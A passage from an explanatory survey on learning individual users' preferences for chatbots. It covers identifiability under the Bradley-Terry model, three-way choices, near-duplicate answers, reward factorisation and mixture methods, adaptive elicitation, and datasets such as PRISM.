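| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Everyone's preference changes at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
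| Half always prefer blunt, half always warm | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Uneven results are just as ambiguous. If the blunt answer wins 70% of the votes, the other 30% of people may firmly prefer the warm one. Or 40% may prefer the blunt answer, while 60% don't care and pick at random, and nobody prefers the warm one.

Saravanan and colleagues suggest averaging out disagreement that comes from noise, personalising where disagreement persists, and asking a further question where many people decline to choose. They simulated all three situations, with 512 single picks for each pair. A rule that used only those picks did little better than chance at choosing the right approach. Adding up to 64 repeated picks and 64 picks with a "no preference" option made the choice reliable, but adding only one of the two left some situations hard to tell apart. They built the simulations to match their theory, so the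 results confirm the mathematics but don't measure how often each situation occurs among real users.

### Types of user

Ana and Ben disagree about many answers, but if each person judges only one pair, even a wide variety of pairs may not reveal their two types. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows this with a model in which an answer has known features, such as warmth and length, and a user's utility for it is a weighted sum of those features. The weights differ between users, and each user chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model. The question is whether the data determine how the weights are distributed across the population.

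With one comparison per user, choices don't reveal how weights are distributed across users, even with infinitely many users. In the proof, half the users have one set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite. If the first half picks an answer with probability σ(gap), the second half picks it with probability 1 − σ(gap), so each answer in every pair is chosen half the time overall. The same happens if everyone's weights are twice as large or all zero.

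Populations that aren't evenly balanced can also look alike. Suppose 60% of users have one set of weights and 40% have the opposite set. The answer that the 60% prefer wins with probability

0.6 × σ(gap) + 0.4 × (1 − σ(gap)) = 0.4 + 0.2 × σ(gap)

Suppose 60% of users have one set of weights and 40% have the opposite weights. If a user in the majority chooses the first of two answers with probability σ(gap), the expected share of all users who choose it is 0.6 × σ(gap) + 0.4 × (1 − σ(gap)), or 0.2 × σ(gap) + 0.4. A second population, in which 20% of users have the majority's weights and 80% are indifferent to everything, gives 0.2 × σ(gap) + 0.8 × 0.5, which equals the first population's share for every pair of answers. A developer who sees only these shares couldn't tell a large minority with opposite preferences from a large majority with no preferences.

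Offering a third answer can distinguish users who disagree from users who are indifferent. Suppose half the users value a warm, a medium and a blunt answer at 3, 0 and −3, and the other half value them at −3, 0 and 3. Every pair still splits 50-50. When people choose their favourite of all three, 5% pick the medium answer, compared with 33% if everyone were indifferent.

Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem from econometrics, which Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari published in 2012, that makes this general. One pick per user from three or more answers is enough to determine the whole distribution of weights, given unlimited users and these conditions:

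- Utility is a weighted sum of known features, and the noise in each choice has the Gumbel shape.
- The distribution of weights doesn't have very heavy tails. Technically, it must satisfy the Carleman condition, which ensures that the averages of the weights' powers determine the distribution. Normal distributions satisfy it.
- The answers' features vary freely in every direction, over a range that includes zero.
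- Users' weights are unrelated to the features of the answers they see.

A full ranking of three answers also works, because it includes the favourite.

The paper proves that binary choices fail when each user makes only one comparison, but it claims that they fail for any finite number of comparisons per user. Its case against pairs is therefore narrower than its subtitle, *The Necessity of Ternary Preferences*, suggests. Suppose warmth is the only feature and w is the weight a user gives it. Single comparisons determine the population averages of w, w³, w⁵ and so on, but not those of w², w⁴ and the other even powers, which describe how far tastes spread out in both directions. Developers can work out the even averages if they also know how often users pick the warmer answer both times or the cooler answer both times. Under the theorem's other conditions, two comparisons per user would therefore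 also be enough, as long as developers record that the same person made both.

Developers can identify types of user from pairwise choices even without a record of who chose, if there are few enough types. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, studied populations with two types of user, each following its own Bradley-Terry model. Five answers give ten pairwise probabilities, and the model has nine unknowns (four score gaps for each type, plus the share of users in the first type). They proved that with five or more answers, the probabilities determine the unknowns in all but a vanishingly small set of cases. One exception is two equal groups with exactly opposite tastes. Real groups are unlikely to be exact opposites. However, the proof assumes that developers know every probability perfectly, and populations close to an exception would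 presumably take a great deal of data to tell apart.

Chidambaram and colleagues compared choices between two phrases with choices among three, using simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice, and an algorithm sorted the users into types and trained a policy for each type. For the two opposite personalities, the best policy agreed with 58% of choices when users had picked from three phrases, compared with 52% and 55% when they had picked from two. For the third personality, picking from three was slightly worse, at 63% against 65%. Policies trained with the true personalities known scored 71% to 77%, so the third option closed only part of the gap.

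Even where the theorem applies, it describes only the population. It might show that 40% of users like warmth, but not whether Ana is one of them, and a single pick from her is weak evidence. To work out one user's weights from that user's pairs alone, developers need at least as many sufficiently different pairs as there are weights, and must know how often the user picks each answer in each pair. This is impractical for a reward model with thousands of features.

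The theorem also depends heavily on its assumptions about utility. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) notes that, in general, different distributions of preferences can produce identical choices. Suppose everyone prefers the blunt and warm answers to two others, one bulleted and one laid out as a table. Half of people prefer blunt to warm, and half prefer bullets to tables. If each person makes only one pick, from any selection of the four answers, the results can't show whether the people who prefer blunt to warm are also the ones who prefer bullets to tables, but a complete ranking from each person would.

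### Red buses and near-duplicates

Choices from three answers create a further problem if developers analyse them with the usual model. That model assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means the odds between two answers stay the same whatever else is on offer. The economist Gérard Debreu raised the standard objection in 1960, and people now usually explain it with buses. Suppose half of commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. Under the assumption, the car and the red bus must stay equally popular, and since the two buses are equally popular too, each option should get a third of commuters. But a bus's colour gives drivers no reason to switch, so half of commuters still drive and a quarter take each bus.

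Language models often produce several answers that differ only in wording. Suppose half of users prefer a blunt answer and half prefer a warm one. If a reworded version of the warm answer is added, the blunt answer should still get 50% of picks, because the two warm answers split the other half. The Bradley-Terry model, extended to three answers, instead predicts 33%, because it gives all three the same score.

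In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) show how this can reverse a reward model's scores. They considered questions with one short answer from GPT-3.5 and three answers from GPT-4 that were more informative, and assumed that a large majority of people preferred the informative style. The standard method gave the short answers higher scores. To see why, suppose 70% of people prefer the informative style and spread their picks evenly over the three informative answers. Each of those answers gets about 23% of the picks, while the short answer gets 30%. When the researchers used one answer of each kind, the informative answer scored higher.

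So offering more answers gives developers more information but can make a reward model worse, unless they also change the model. Letting the model assign different tastes to different users helps, because the assumption could hold for Ana and Ben separately and still fail for the two together. However, near-duplicates can also cause errors in a model fitted to Ana alone. If she picks blunt over warm 60% of the time because her mood varies, a mood that favours one warm answer will also favour its near-duplicate. Adding the duplicate would leave the blunt answer at about 60%, while the model predicts 43%.

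Giving similar answers less weight would help, but developers would need to define similarity. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) defines approximate clones as answers that are close by some measure, such as the distance between their numerical representations, and that every annotator values almost equally. Developers can compute the distance, but they can't tell from one comparison per person whether every annotator values the answers almost equally.

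Independence can also fail without duplicates. The Stanford course slides *Whose Preferences?* give examples from peer review. A reviewer who has just read two similar papers may not want a third, and an exceptional paper can make a decent one look mediocre. A model that assumes independence treats these reactions as errors.

### Which preferences go together

The bus problem arises because people who like one bus also like the other, so their utilities for the two are correlated. Personalisation relies on correlations of this kind. If people who like short answers to one question tend to like short answers to others, a model can predict the rest of Ana's choices from a few of them.

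In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) asked what data reveal these correlations. In their model, the utilities of the answers follow a joint normal distribution across choices, with an average for each answer and a correlation for each pair. They proved that for three or more answers, infinitely many such models fit any given set of pairwise probabilities. In the simplest case, all the averages are equal and every pair splits 50-50, whatever the correlations are.

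In the general case, how often one answer beats another depends only on the average gap between their utilities divided by the spread of that gap. Three answers have two independent average gaps and three spreads, but the unit of measurement is arbitrary, which removes one unknown. That leaves four unknowns and only three pairwise probabilities to determine them. Letting people pick from all three answers adds two more independent probabilities, and the researchers proved that this is enough. They extended the proof to any number of answers by combining results from different sets of three. The proof requires that no answer's utility can be predicted exactly from the others', beyond what the arbitrary zero point implies.

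They also bounded the number of rankings of three answers needed for a good estimate. The bound grows with the square of the total number of answers, which is close to the best possible. It also depends on the frequency of the rarest ordering of any three answers, and halving that frequency multiplies the bound by almost 17 million. The bound covers the worst case, so far fewer rankings might be enough for a real dataset. Still, the method suits a fixed set of options better than chatbot answers, most of which appear in only one comparison.

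In the experiments, each model received a person's ranking of four items and predicted which of two others the person would prefer. On simulated data with equal averages and strong correlations, the model trained on choices among three items was right 79% of the time, while the model trained on pairs and the standard model without correlations were both right 50% of the time. On real data, its advantage over the standard model was much smaller, at 68% against 66% for sushi and almost nothing for films and jokes. The researchers explain that some items in these datasets are more popular than others, so a model can predict many choices without using correlations.

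Correlations mattered more when the researchers designed a menu of two sushi. The standard model produced a menu of fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which are both popular, but largely with the same people. With the model trained on choices among three options, the menu had sea urchin instead of fatty tuna. Sea urchin divides opinion and appeals to people who don't like tuna much.

### Strong feelings or steady choices

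Choices cannot reveal some facts, such as how strongly a person feels, however many answers the person sees and however often they choose. The Bradley-Terry model measures differences in utility only relative to the noise in a person's choices. If the differences in utility between answers are all twice as large for Ana as for Ben, but her noise is also twice his, they will choose with the same probabilities from every pair and every larger set. Repeating the questions only gives more precise estimates of those probabilities.

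This ambiguity is mostly harmless in a reward model that serves only Ana, because only the relative sizes of her utility gaps count. It matters when developers compare people, for example to find the answer with the highest average utility or to decide who would benefit most from personalisation. For that, they need information beyond the choices themselves, such as how much people would pay to swap one answer for another.

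Inattention causes a related problem. *Users as Annotators* (2025) compares a user who pays full attention and prefers one chatbot 60% of the time with a user who always prefers that chatbot but pays attention only one time in five and otherwise guesses. Both pick it 60% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), but the second user has far more to gain from personalisation. More varied questions would help here, because someone who guesses four times in five will often choose wrongly even when one answer is obviously better.

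In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) tried to allow for differences in strength of preference when training a policy. Ordinary DPO multiplies every gap in reward by the same number, β. MixDPO treats β as random, learns its distribution during training, and averages the predicted probability over that distribution. Suppose β is 0.5 for half of all choices and 4 for the other half. The better answer is then chosen 80% of the time when the gap is 1, and 91% when it is 3. A fixed β that gave 80% for the smaller gap would give over 98% for the larger one. MixDPO can therefore fit data in which people sometimes reject a much better answer, without making all gaps small.

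The researchers report that MixDPO improved one small language model's overall performance by 11.2 points. GPT-4-Turbo judged performance by comparing the model's answers with those of a model that had not yet been trained on preferences. On PRISM, a dataset of preferences from about 1,500 people in 75 countries, MixDPO also increased the average probability margin between preferred and rejected answers across demographic groups.

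But MixDPO applies the same distribution of β to every comparison, so it doesn't show whether Ana feels more strongly than Ben. Because β is always positive, the model ranks the answers in the same order for everyone, so it can represent people who care more or less about warmth, but not people who dislike it. A wide distribution of β also doesn't necessarily mean that the strength of preference varies. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which studies similar adjustments, warns against reading a fitted scale as a measure of noise, since disagreement may reflect an unclear task or real differences in taste. It also finds that variation in the length of answers can change the fitted scale even when the strength of preference hasn't changed.

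Ratings offer another way to learn about scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, used the scores from 0 to 100 that PRISM's participants gave to answers. A shared reward model scores each answer, and the method then fits two numbers for each person:

person's rating = slope × model's score + offset

A generous rater has a high offset, and someone who uses the whole scale has a steep slope. Most people gave too few ratings to estimate their slope and offset well, so the method pulls each estimate towards the population average, and pulls harder when the estimate is less certain. For 1,394 people, the typical error in predicting a new rating was 25.5 points with one slope and offset for everyone, 23.7 with separate estimates for each person, and 23.3 when those estimates were pulled towards the average.

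The method can't improve predictions of which answer someone prefers, because the offset cancels when one rating is subtracted from another and a positive slope preserves the order of the model's scores. Accuracy on pairs was 68.3% both before and after applying it. Part of the improvement in predicting ratings also remained when Raj shuffled the model's scores so that they carried no information, because knowing that someone rates generously helps to predict their ratings of anything. With reward models trained to judge coherence, the method made predictions worse for two of the three Llama-type models tested. Even with the method, a steep slope for Ana may mean that she feels strongly or just that she likes extreme numbers.

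### Users who write their own questions

All of these results assume that people's tastes are unrelated to the answers they judge. This assumption holds for contractors who receive prompts at random, but ordinary users choose their own. Suppose Ana asks only about job applications and picks blunt answers, while Ben asks only about bereavement and picks warm ones. They may have different tastes, or they may both like blunt advice about jobs and warm advice about grief. If a developer wrongly concludes that Ana likes bluntness in general, the chatbot will be curt with her when someone dies. Collecting more of the same data won't fix this, and neither will asking her the same questions again or showing her three answers instead of two.

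Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe this as confounding, a term from the study of cause and effect. In their example, medical experts ask specialised questions and like the jargon-filled answers they receive. A model trained on these choices may learn that jargon suits medical questions, when it suits only experts. Even when the data records who is an expert, each kind of user must also have some chance of judging each kind of prompt and answer, a condition known as overlap.

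They tested the effect of having no overlap on the Anthropic dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements, using a version that labels every pair by both standards. They gave the reward models each simulated user's standard, and varied how often users saw the kind of prompt that matched it. When users saw only matching prompts, the models did well on new prompts that also matched. But when the models had to predict how a user who cared about helpfulness would judge prompts from the harmlessness set, or the reverse, accuracy fell below 55%. Accuracy rose as more users judged both kinds of prompt. Giving the model a separate output for each standard and training it to ignore clues about the kind of prompt also helped, but neither was enough when there was no overlap at all.

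These models had access to each user's standard, which real developers do not. The most direct remedy is to ask users to compare answers to a few randomly chosen prompts, so that Ana and Ben both judge answers about jobs and about grief. Developers would need to keep doing this after personalising a chatbot, because once it writes only blunt answers for Ana, they can no longer tell from her choices whether she would have liked a warm one.

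## Reward models fitted to individual users

A dozen comparisons each from Ana and Ben are too few to train a separate reward network for each of them. Developers who know who made each choice therefore usually split the model into a large part trained on everyone's choices and a small part for each user. The Bradley-Terry formula still applies to each person's choices, but with that person's own utilities. The methods differ mainly in how they compute those utilities from the shared and personal parts.

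### A weighted sum of shared scores

Three groups proposed almost the same design in 2025, known as reward factorisation: Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*; Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*; and Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. Each answer gets several scores instead of one, and each user has a weight for every score:

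Ana's utility = (her first weight × first score) + (her second weight × second score) + …

The functions that compute the scores are called *basis rewards*. They might measure something like brevity or warmth. All users share the same basis rewards, but the list of weights, or *weight vector*, is specific to Ana.

The idea comes from recommender systems. In a table with a row for each user and a column for each film, each cell holds the user's utility for that film. Most cells are unknown, but if tastes vary in only a few ways, a few numbers per row and per column are enough to fill them in. A film service can store the numbers for every film, but a chatbot has too many possible answers for that, so a network computes each answer's numbers from its text. Bose and colleagues start with an existing reward model, which turns each prompt and answer into 4,096 numbers and then into a score, and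 replace its last layer with one that outputs several scores.

Developers fit the basis rewards and the training users' weights together, using the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Each comparison needs a label identifying who made it, though an anonymous ID is enough. For a new user, developers freeze the basis rewards and fit only that user's weights. This is logistic regression with the differences in basis scores as inputs, which is quick and can't get stuck in a false optimum.

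Suppose training has produced two basis rewards, brevity and warmth. A new user, Ana, makes three comparisons. The table shows how the answer she picked each time differed from the one she rejected.

| Ana's pick | Difference in brevity | Difference in warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Much shorter and much colder | +3 | −3 |
| Shorter and a little colder | +2 | −1 |
| Equally long and warmer | 0 | +2 |

Bose and colleagues require the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, which leaves one unknown here. If Ana's weight for brevity is w, her weight for warmth is 1 − w, and the three utility gaps are 6w − 3, 3w − 1 and 2 − 2w. The probability of all three picks is 23% with equal weights and 42% with all the weight on brevity. It peaks at 43% when w is 0.91. With that weighting, Ana mainly wants short answers but prefers the warmer of two answers that are equally long.

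The model also applies these weights to answers she has never seen. If the blunt answer about the lost job scores 2 for brevity and 0 for warmth, and the warm one scores 0 and 2, their utilities for her are 1.82 and 0.18. The model then predicts that she will pick the blunt answer 84% of the time. But three comparisons leave much doubt about the weights, since a brevity weight of 0.8 would give her three picks a probability of 41%, almost as high as the fitted weight does.

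### Users who dislike what others like

Suppose Chloe finds warmth irritating and picks the colder of two equally long answers. If the warmth scores differ by 2, the utility of her choice minus that of the other answer is −2 times her weight for warmth. No weight of zero or more can make that gap positive, so the best available fit gives warmth no weight and predicts that she is equally likely to pick either answer. Adding a third basis reward for coldness, equal to minus the warmth score, would let the model fit her choice. Training can discover such a basis reward by itself, but only if some training users dislike warmth. Otherwise, the model can't represent Chloe's taste, however many comparisons she makes.

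Barreto and colleagues allow negative weights, and so do Shenfeld and colleagues, who call their version PReF. Chloe can then have a weight of −1 on warmth without a new basis reward being added to the original two, even if everyone before her liked warmth.

Unrestricted weights can also represent how consistent a person is, because doubling all of Chloe's weights doubles all her utility gaps. When data are scarce, however, the estimates can grow without limit. Any weights that are positive for both qualities and larger for brevity correctly predict all three of Ana's choices, and multiplying those weights by ten makes her choices more probable, so there are no best-fitting finite weights. The same thing happened when she picked the blunt answer ten times out of ten. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore add a penalty for large weights. If the penalty is half the sum of the squared weights, Ana's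 best-fitting weights are about 0.81 for brevity and 0.20 for warmth.

### Learning what to score

Developers don't have to name the basis rewards in advance, but training may not find qualities that have names, because different sets of basis rewards can make the same predictions. Doubling every warmth score and halving every user's warmth weight leaves all the predictions unchanged. So does replacing brevity and warmth with their sum and difference, if the weights change to match. When Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe what their model had learned, it produced labels such as "Informal vs. Formal". This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the training data came from simulated users whose tastes the researchers had built from seven known qualities.

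Fitting scores and weights together is harder than fitting weights alone, and the result can depend on the random starting values. Shenfeld and colleagues get a better starting point by putting the users' choices in a table, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. Singular value decomposition approximates the table using a few numbers per row and column, which become the first guesses for the weights and scores. The table is useful only if several people have judged the same pairs, and in most datasets they haven't. For PRISM, the researchers had language models play the users and supply 50 judgements per prompt. With 40 comparisons from each new user, using more than six basis rewards improved the results little further.

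Is it better to collect many comparisons from a few people or a few from many? Barreto and colleagues derived a bound on how far a model's error in the training data can be from its error across the whole population. When m people each make n comparisons, the main term is proportional to

√((variation within people ÷ n + variation between people) ÷ m)

Here, "variation" refers to the model's errors. Asking the same people more questions reduces only the first part of the term, so some error remains even with unlimited comparisons from each person. If the two kinds of variation are equally large, the term is about three times as large with 1,000 comparisons from 10 people as with 1,000 from 100 people.

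The practical lesson of the bound is to recruit more people while still asking each of them several questions. Taken literally, the bound favours a single comparison from each of 1,000 people, but the theory allows the same person to appear repeatedly, and one comparison per person may not reveal how tastes vary.

As a shortcut, Barreto and colleagues also trained an ordinary pooled reward model and then fit only its last layer to each new user. With simulated users, the fitted model predicted choices no better than the pooled model. Pooled training does little to make a model represent qualities that some people like and others dislike, because their effects on its single score largely cancel out.

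### Computing a taste in one pass

Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses two networks shared by all users. The first, an encoder, turns a user's past comparisons into a list of numbers called the latent code. The second takes an answer and this code and outputs a utility score, which doesn't have to be a weighted sum. Only the code differs between users, and the encoder computes it for a new user in one pass, without further fitting.

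During training, the encoder outputs a range of plausible codes, and the second network predicts the user's choices from a code drawn at random from that range. A penalty keeps the ranges close to a standard shape, so a new user's code is likely to resemble those the second network was trained on. When each user supplies little data, the networks may learn to ignore the code and give everyone the same scores, a failure called posterior collapse. The encoder may also benefit little from extra data. In tests by Shenfeld and colleagues, its results stopped improving after 10 comparisons, while PReF's improved slightly between 10 and 20.

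*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* combines an encoder with a weighted sum of basis rewards. The encoder turns each of Ana's comparisons into an estimated position in a space of tastes, with a variance for the estimate's uncertainty. The method then averages these positions, giving more weight to those with lower variance. If one comparison puts her at 0 with a variance of 1 and another puts her at 1 with a variance of 4, the combined estimate is 0.2 with a variance of 0.8. Each basis reward also has a position and variance, and it gets more weight in the sum the closer it is to Ana.

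The combined variance falls with every comparison, even when two comparisons conflict, so it is a better measure of the amount of evidence than of contradictions in a user's choices.

The method also moves predictions closer to 50% when the basis rewards disagree. Suppose Ana gives equal weight to two of them, and one scores the blunt answer 4 points higher than the alternative while the other scores them equally. The average gap is 2, from which the Bradley-Terry formula predicts an 88% chance that Ana prefers the blunt answer. The method shrinks this gap and predicts 78%.

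### Ideal answers

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from Coombs's ideal-point model, in which people prefer the option closest to their ideal. A shared network places every answer in a space where each user has an ideal point. To avoid learning each user's point from scratch, the method learns a few prototypes, which are ideal points for typical users, and treats each user's ideal point as a weighted average of them. For a new user, it learns only the weights, which can't be negative and must add up to 1.

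Suppose only length mattered and the prototypes were 30 and 200 words. Ana's ideal would be 30 words. Someone with equal weights would have an ideal of 115 words and would prefer an answer of that length to either extreme. With two basis rewards instead, one for brevity and one for length, equal weights would make the rewards cancel out, leaving that person indifferent to length.

When the space is simple enough for averages to carry over directly, an ideal-point model is the same as reward factorisation with one basis reward per prototype, equal to minus the squared distance from that prototype. Ideal points therefore have the same weakness as non-negative weights. A user who wants ten-word answers lies outside the range of the prototypes, and the closest the model can get is 30 words. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding prototypes as new kinds of user appear.

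In a simplified version of the method, the error from fitting a new user is provably at most proportional to √(number of prototypes ÷ number of comparisons), ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of dimensions in the space affects only the error from the shared part of the model, which shrinks as more people take part in training. A new user therefore needs only a few comparisons when there are few prototypes, but halving the error bound takes four times as many comparisons.

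### Types of user

A mixture model assumes instead that there are a few types of user, each with its own reward model. If developers don't know which type made a choice, they average the types' predicted probabilities, not their scores. Suppose two types are equally likely, and the score gap in favour of the blunt answer is 4 for one and −1 for the other. The average gap is 1.5, which would give a user with blended tastes an 82% chance of choosing the blunt answer. Averaging the two probabilities gives 63%, which is the chance for a user who belongs to one type or the other.

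Expectation-maximisation, a standard algorithm for fitting mixtures, alternates between two steps. The first step estimates the probability that each user belongs to each type. If two types are equally common, and each of Ana's three picks has a probability of 0.8 under the first type and 0.4 under the second, she belongs to the first with probability 0.8³ ÷ (0.8³ + 0.4³), or 89%. The second step refits each type's model, weighting Ana's comparisons at 89% for the first type and 11% for the second. Chidambaram and colleagues used this procedure with DPO to train a policy for each type directly. For a new user, only the first step is necessary.

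*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) makes the weights of the types depend on the prompt. The first stage of training fits several reward models to ordinary comparisons, with no record of who made them. The second stage trains a small network, the router, to weight the models according to written context, such as an instruction to be scientifically rigorous. After each comparison, the router's target weight for a model goes up if that model gave the actual choice a high probability. In the experiments, the second stage used 50 comparisons for each quality a user might ask for.

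The router relies on what Ana says she wants, so it needs no comparisons from her but can't account for a taste she hasn't mentioned. Shen and colleagues also tried setting the weights directly from 16 labelled comparisons per quality, which is closer to learning from a user's choices. On average, this worked about as well as the router on one dataset and clearly better on the other.

### Putting a taste into words

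The user-specific part of a reward model can also be text. SynthesizeMe (Ryan et al., 2025) has a language model propose reasons for a user's past choices, check whether those reasons help predict other choices, and write a description of the user, called a persona. The persona and a few informative past comparisons then go into the prompt of a model that judges new answers. P-GenRM (2026) trains the judge to write a persona and scoring criteria suited to the situation before it scores an answer, and also draws on users with similar tastes. Both methods use the same language model for all users, so a new user needs a new description instead of new weights.

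Ana could read her persona and correct it, which she couldn't do with a latent code. But a language model may produce a plausible explanation for choices that were partly mistakes. It may also fail to find the pattern in her choices. Barreto and colleagues put ten of a user's comparisons into the prompts of Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, without asking for a persona first, and the models predicted new choices no better than chance. The test was hard because the simulated users' preferences depended on features like the number of adverbs, which few real people would notice.

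### Choosing the next comparison

*Elicitation* means finding out a person's preferences by asking questions or observing choices. It takes fewer questions if each one depends on the answers so far. PReF selects the pair for which the predicted utility gap is most uncertain. For a pair whose basis scores differ by the vector d, the uncertainty is proportional to

√(dᵀ H⁻¹ d)

The matrix H measures how much information the earlier comparisons provide about each combination of weights. Comparisons add more to H when their outcomes were harder to predict.

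Ana's first three comparisons mostly set brevity against warmth, so they show how she trades one for the other but give little information about how much she values the two combined. With the earlier penalised weights, the reward gap between a short, warm answer and a long, cold one is about 1.7 times as uncertain as the gap between a short, cold answer and a long, warm one, if the scores differ by the same amounts in both pairs. PReF would therefore choose the first pair for her next comparison and use a language model to write two answers with those traits.

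The rule has a drawback in this example. The model already gives an 88% chance that Ana will pick the short, warm answer, so her choice would mainly show how consistent she is. A developer who only wanted to pick the best draft for her might learn more from another question about the trade-off. Still, with simulated users, 15 comparisons selected by the rule were as useful as more than 40 random ones. PReF also chooses the prompts itself, which keeps Ana's questions from all being about jobs and Ben's from all being about grief.

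Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, solve the narrower problem of finding the best of about 20 existing answers to one prompt. Their method, UserAlign, needs no data from other users. It describes each answer with numbers from an existing language model and looks for weights on those numbers that explain the user's choices. At each step, it asks the user to choose between the answer that currently looks best and the one that could beat it by the most under any weights still plausible. It stops when no other answer could be better by more than a set amount.

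UserAlign is fast because it treats every choice as free of error. Each pick rules out all the weights that would have favoured the other answer, whereas under the Bradley-Terry model it would only make them less likely. This is risky because one mistake can rule out the right weights for good, unless the user's choices become so inconsistent that no weights fit them all and the method falls back on the most likely estimate. If Ana picks her true favourite four times in five, the chance that ten picks contain no mistake is about 11%.

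Pădurean and colleagues tested the method with 960 people. Among those who judged food suggestions by their own tastes, 86% preferred the answer UserAlign found after ten comparisons over the chatbot's default answer. When the ten pairs were random, 77% preferred the resulting answer over the default. With 120 people in each group, chance could explain much of the difference. UserAlign also starts afresh with every prompt. Ten questions may be acceptable for choosing a picture to hang at home, but few people would answer that many to decide what to cook.

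### How different the users need to be

Reward factorisation learns what to score from other users, so it matters who those users are. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, studied a chatbot that serves a fixed group of users, refits its basis rewards and weights after every choice, and does not deliberately explore. Kang measured regret, the utility users lose when the model's top-ranked answer isn't their real favourite.

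According to the theorem, if the users are diverse enough, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the chatbot runs. If they aren't, worst-case regret for any learning method in a broad class grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. Growth at exactly that rate is slow, doubling the total between a thousand rounds and a million.

Users are diverse enough if any error in the basis rewards that would change someone's top answer also affects the utilities that users' choices reveal. This always holds if no combination of the basis rewards has zero weight for every user. If everyone in a group ignored warmth, the group would fail this test, because nobody's choices would help train the warmth score.

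Kang also assumes that the possible models form a bounded, well-behaved set, and that each user's favourite answer always beats the runner-up by at least a fixed margin. These assumptions may matter more to the result than diversity does. The proof that diversity is necessary uses two possible models with nearly identical scores but different top answers, a pair that the fixed margin seems to rule out. Kang's theorem for data collected in advance also gives a fast learning rate under the same two assumptions, without requiring diversity. The argument that diversity is sufficient is therefore more convincing than the argument that it is necessary.

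The need for diversity is clearer with new users, whom the theorem doesn't cover. If all earlier users ignored warmth, the model has no reliable warmth score to multiply by Ben's weight on warmth when he joins.

Kang's simulation had ten users and ten basis rewards. Regret levelled off within 200,000 rounds, as predicted, but that is about 20,000 choices per user. The online experiment included only a diverse group, so it didn't test what happens without diversity.

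### How much of the Bradley-Terry model remains

All these methods drop the assumption that everyone has the same utilities. Most keep nearly all the other assumptions, as the table shows. The numbers of comparisons are those researchers used in tests, and collecting that many doesn't guarantee a good fit.

| Source | Personal part | Comparisons from a new user | Other assumptions dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
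| Bose and colleagues | Weights of zero or more | About 4, 9 or 50, depending on the dataset | None |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Weights of either sign | 5 to 20 | None |
| Barreto and colleagues | Weights of either sign | 10 to 50 | None |
| Poddar and colleagues | Latent code | 5 to 20 | None |
| *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* | Position and variance | As few as 1 | Probabilities depend only on the utility gap |
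| Chen and colleagues | Weights on prototypes | 10 to 20 | The noise has the Gumbel shape |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | Probability of each type | 1 | Log-odds add up, unless the user's type is certain |
| Shen and colleagues | Written context | None | Log-odds add up, unless one type has all the weight |
| Pădurean and colleagues | Weights for one prompt | 5 to 20 for each prompt | Choices are noisy |

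A model that gives Ana one fixed set of weights or one latent code assigns a single utility to each answer, so it can't represent a cycle in her preferences. A mixture model can represent one if she switches between types. A judge that works from a written persona isn't constrained to a single utility per answer, and may produce cycles that aren't in her preferences.

None of the methods in the table tracks how a person's taste changes over time. They also treat each choice as evidence of what the person values, so a personal reward model will learn the effects of Ana's skimming as readily as her taste for brevity.

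## How well personal reward models predict individual choices

A reward model that can represent a person's taste may still fail to learn it from a dozen comparisons. The usual test is *held-out accuracy*, the share of choices not used in fitting that the model predicts correctly. Random guessing gives 50%. On real people's choices, most personal reward models have done no better than a single model fitted to everyone's pooled choices, and several have done worse.

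### Who made the comparisons

Many of these studies use the PRISM dataset, in which each participant held five or six conversations with various chatbots, often about values or controversial topics, and rated the competing answers. Researchers then turn the ratings into pairs. Raj obtained 26,876 pairs from 1,391 participants, or about 19 each. These carry less information than 19 separate choices would, because several pairs can come from one set of ratings and a participant's pairs often concern the same topic.

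Community Alignment is larger, with about 15,000 participants in five countries, and some made hundreds of comparisons. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) used data from 200 of the participants who had judged at least 50 pairs in English.

In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) built a test called PersonalRewardBench by filtering PRISM and a public set of Chatbot Arena votes. They kept people with at least five comparisons, used GPT-4o-mini to pick out questions on which tastes might differ, and kept only the pairs on which five AI judges disagreed most. About half of PRISM's participants remained after filtering, but only 131 of 13,383 Arena users did.

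| Data | People | Comparisons per person |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, as Raj used it | 1,391 | About 19 on average |
| Community Alignment, as Eldagla and colleagues used it | 200 | Median 225 |
| PersonalRewardBench, PRISM part | 723 | Median 22 |
| PersonalRewardBench, Arena part | 131 | Median 7 |

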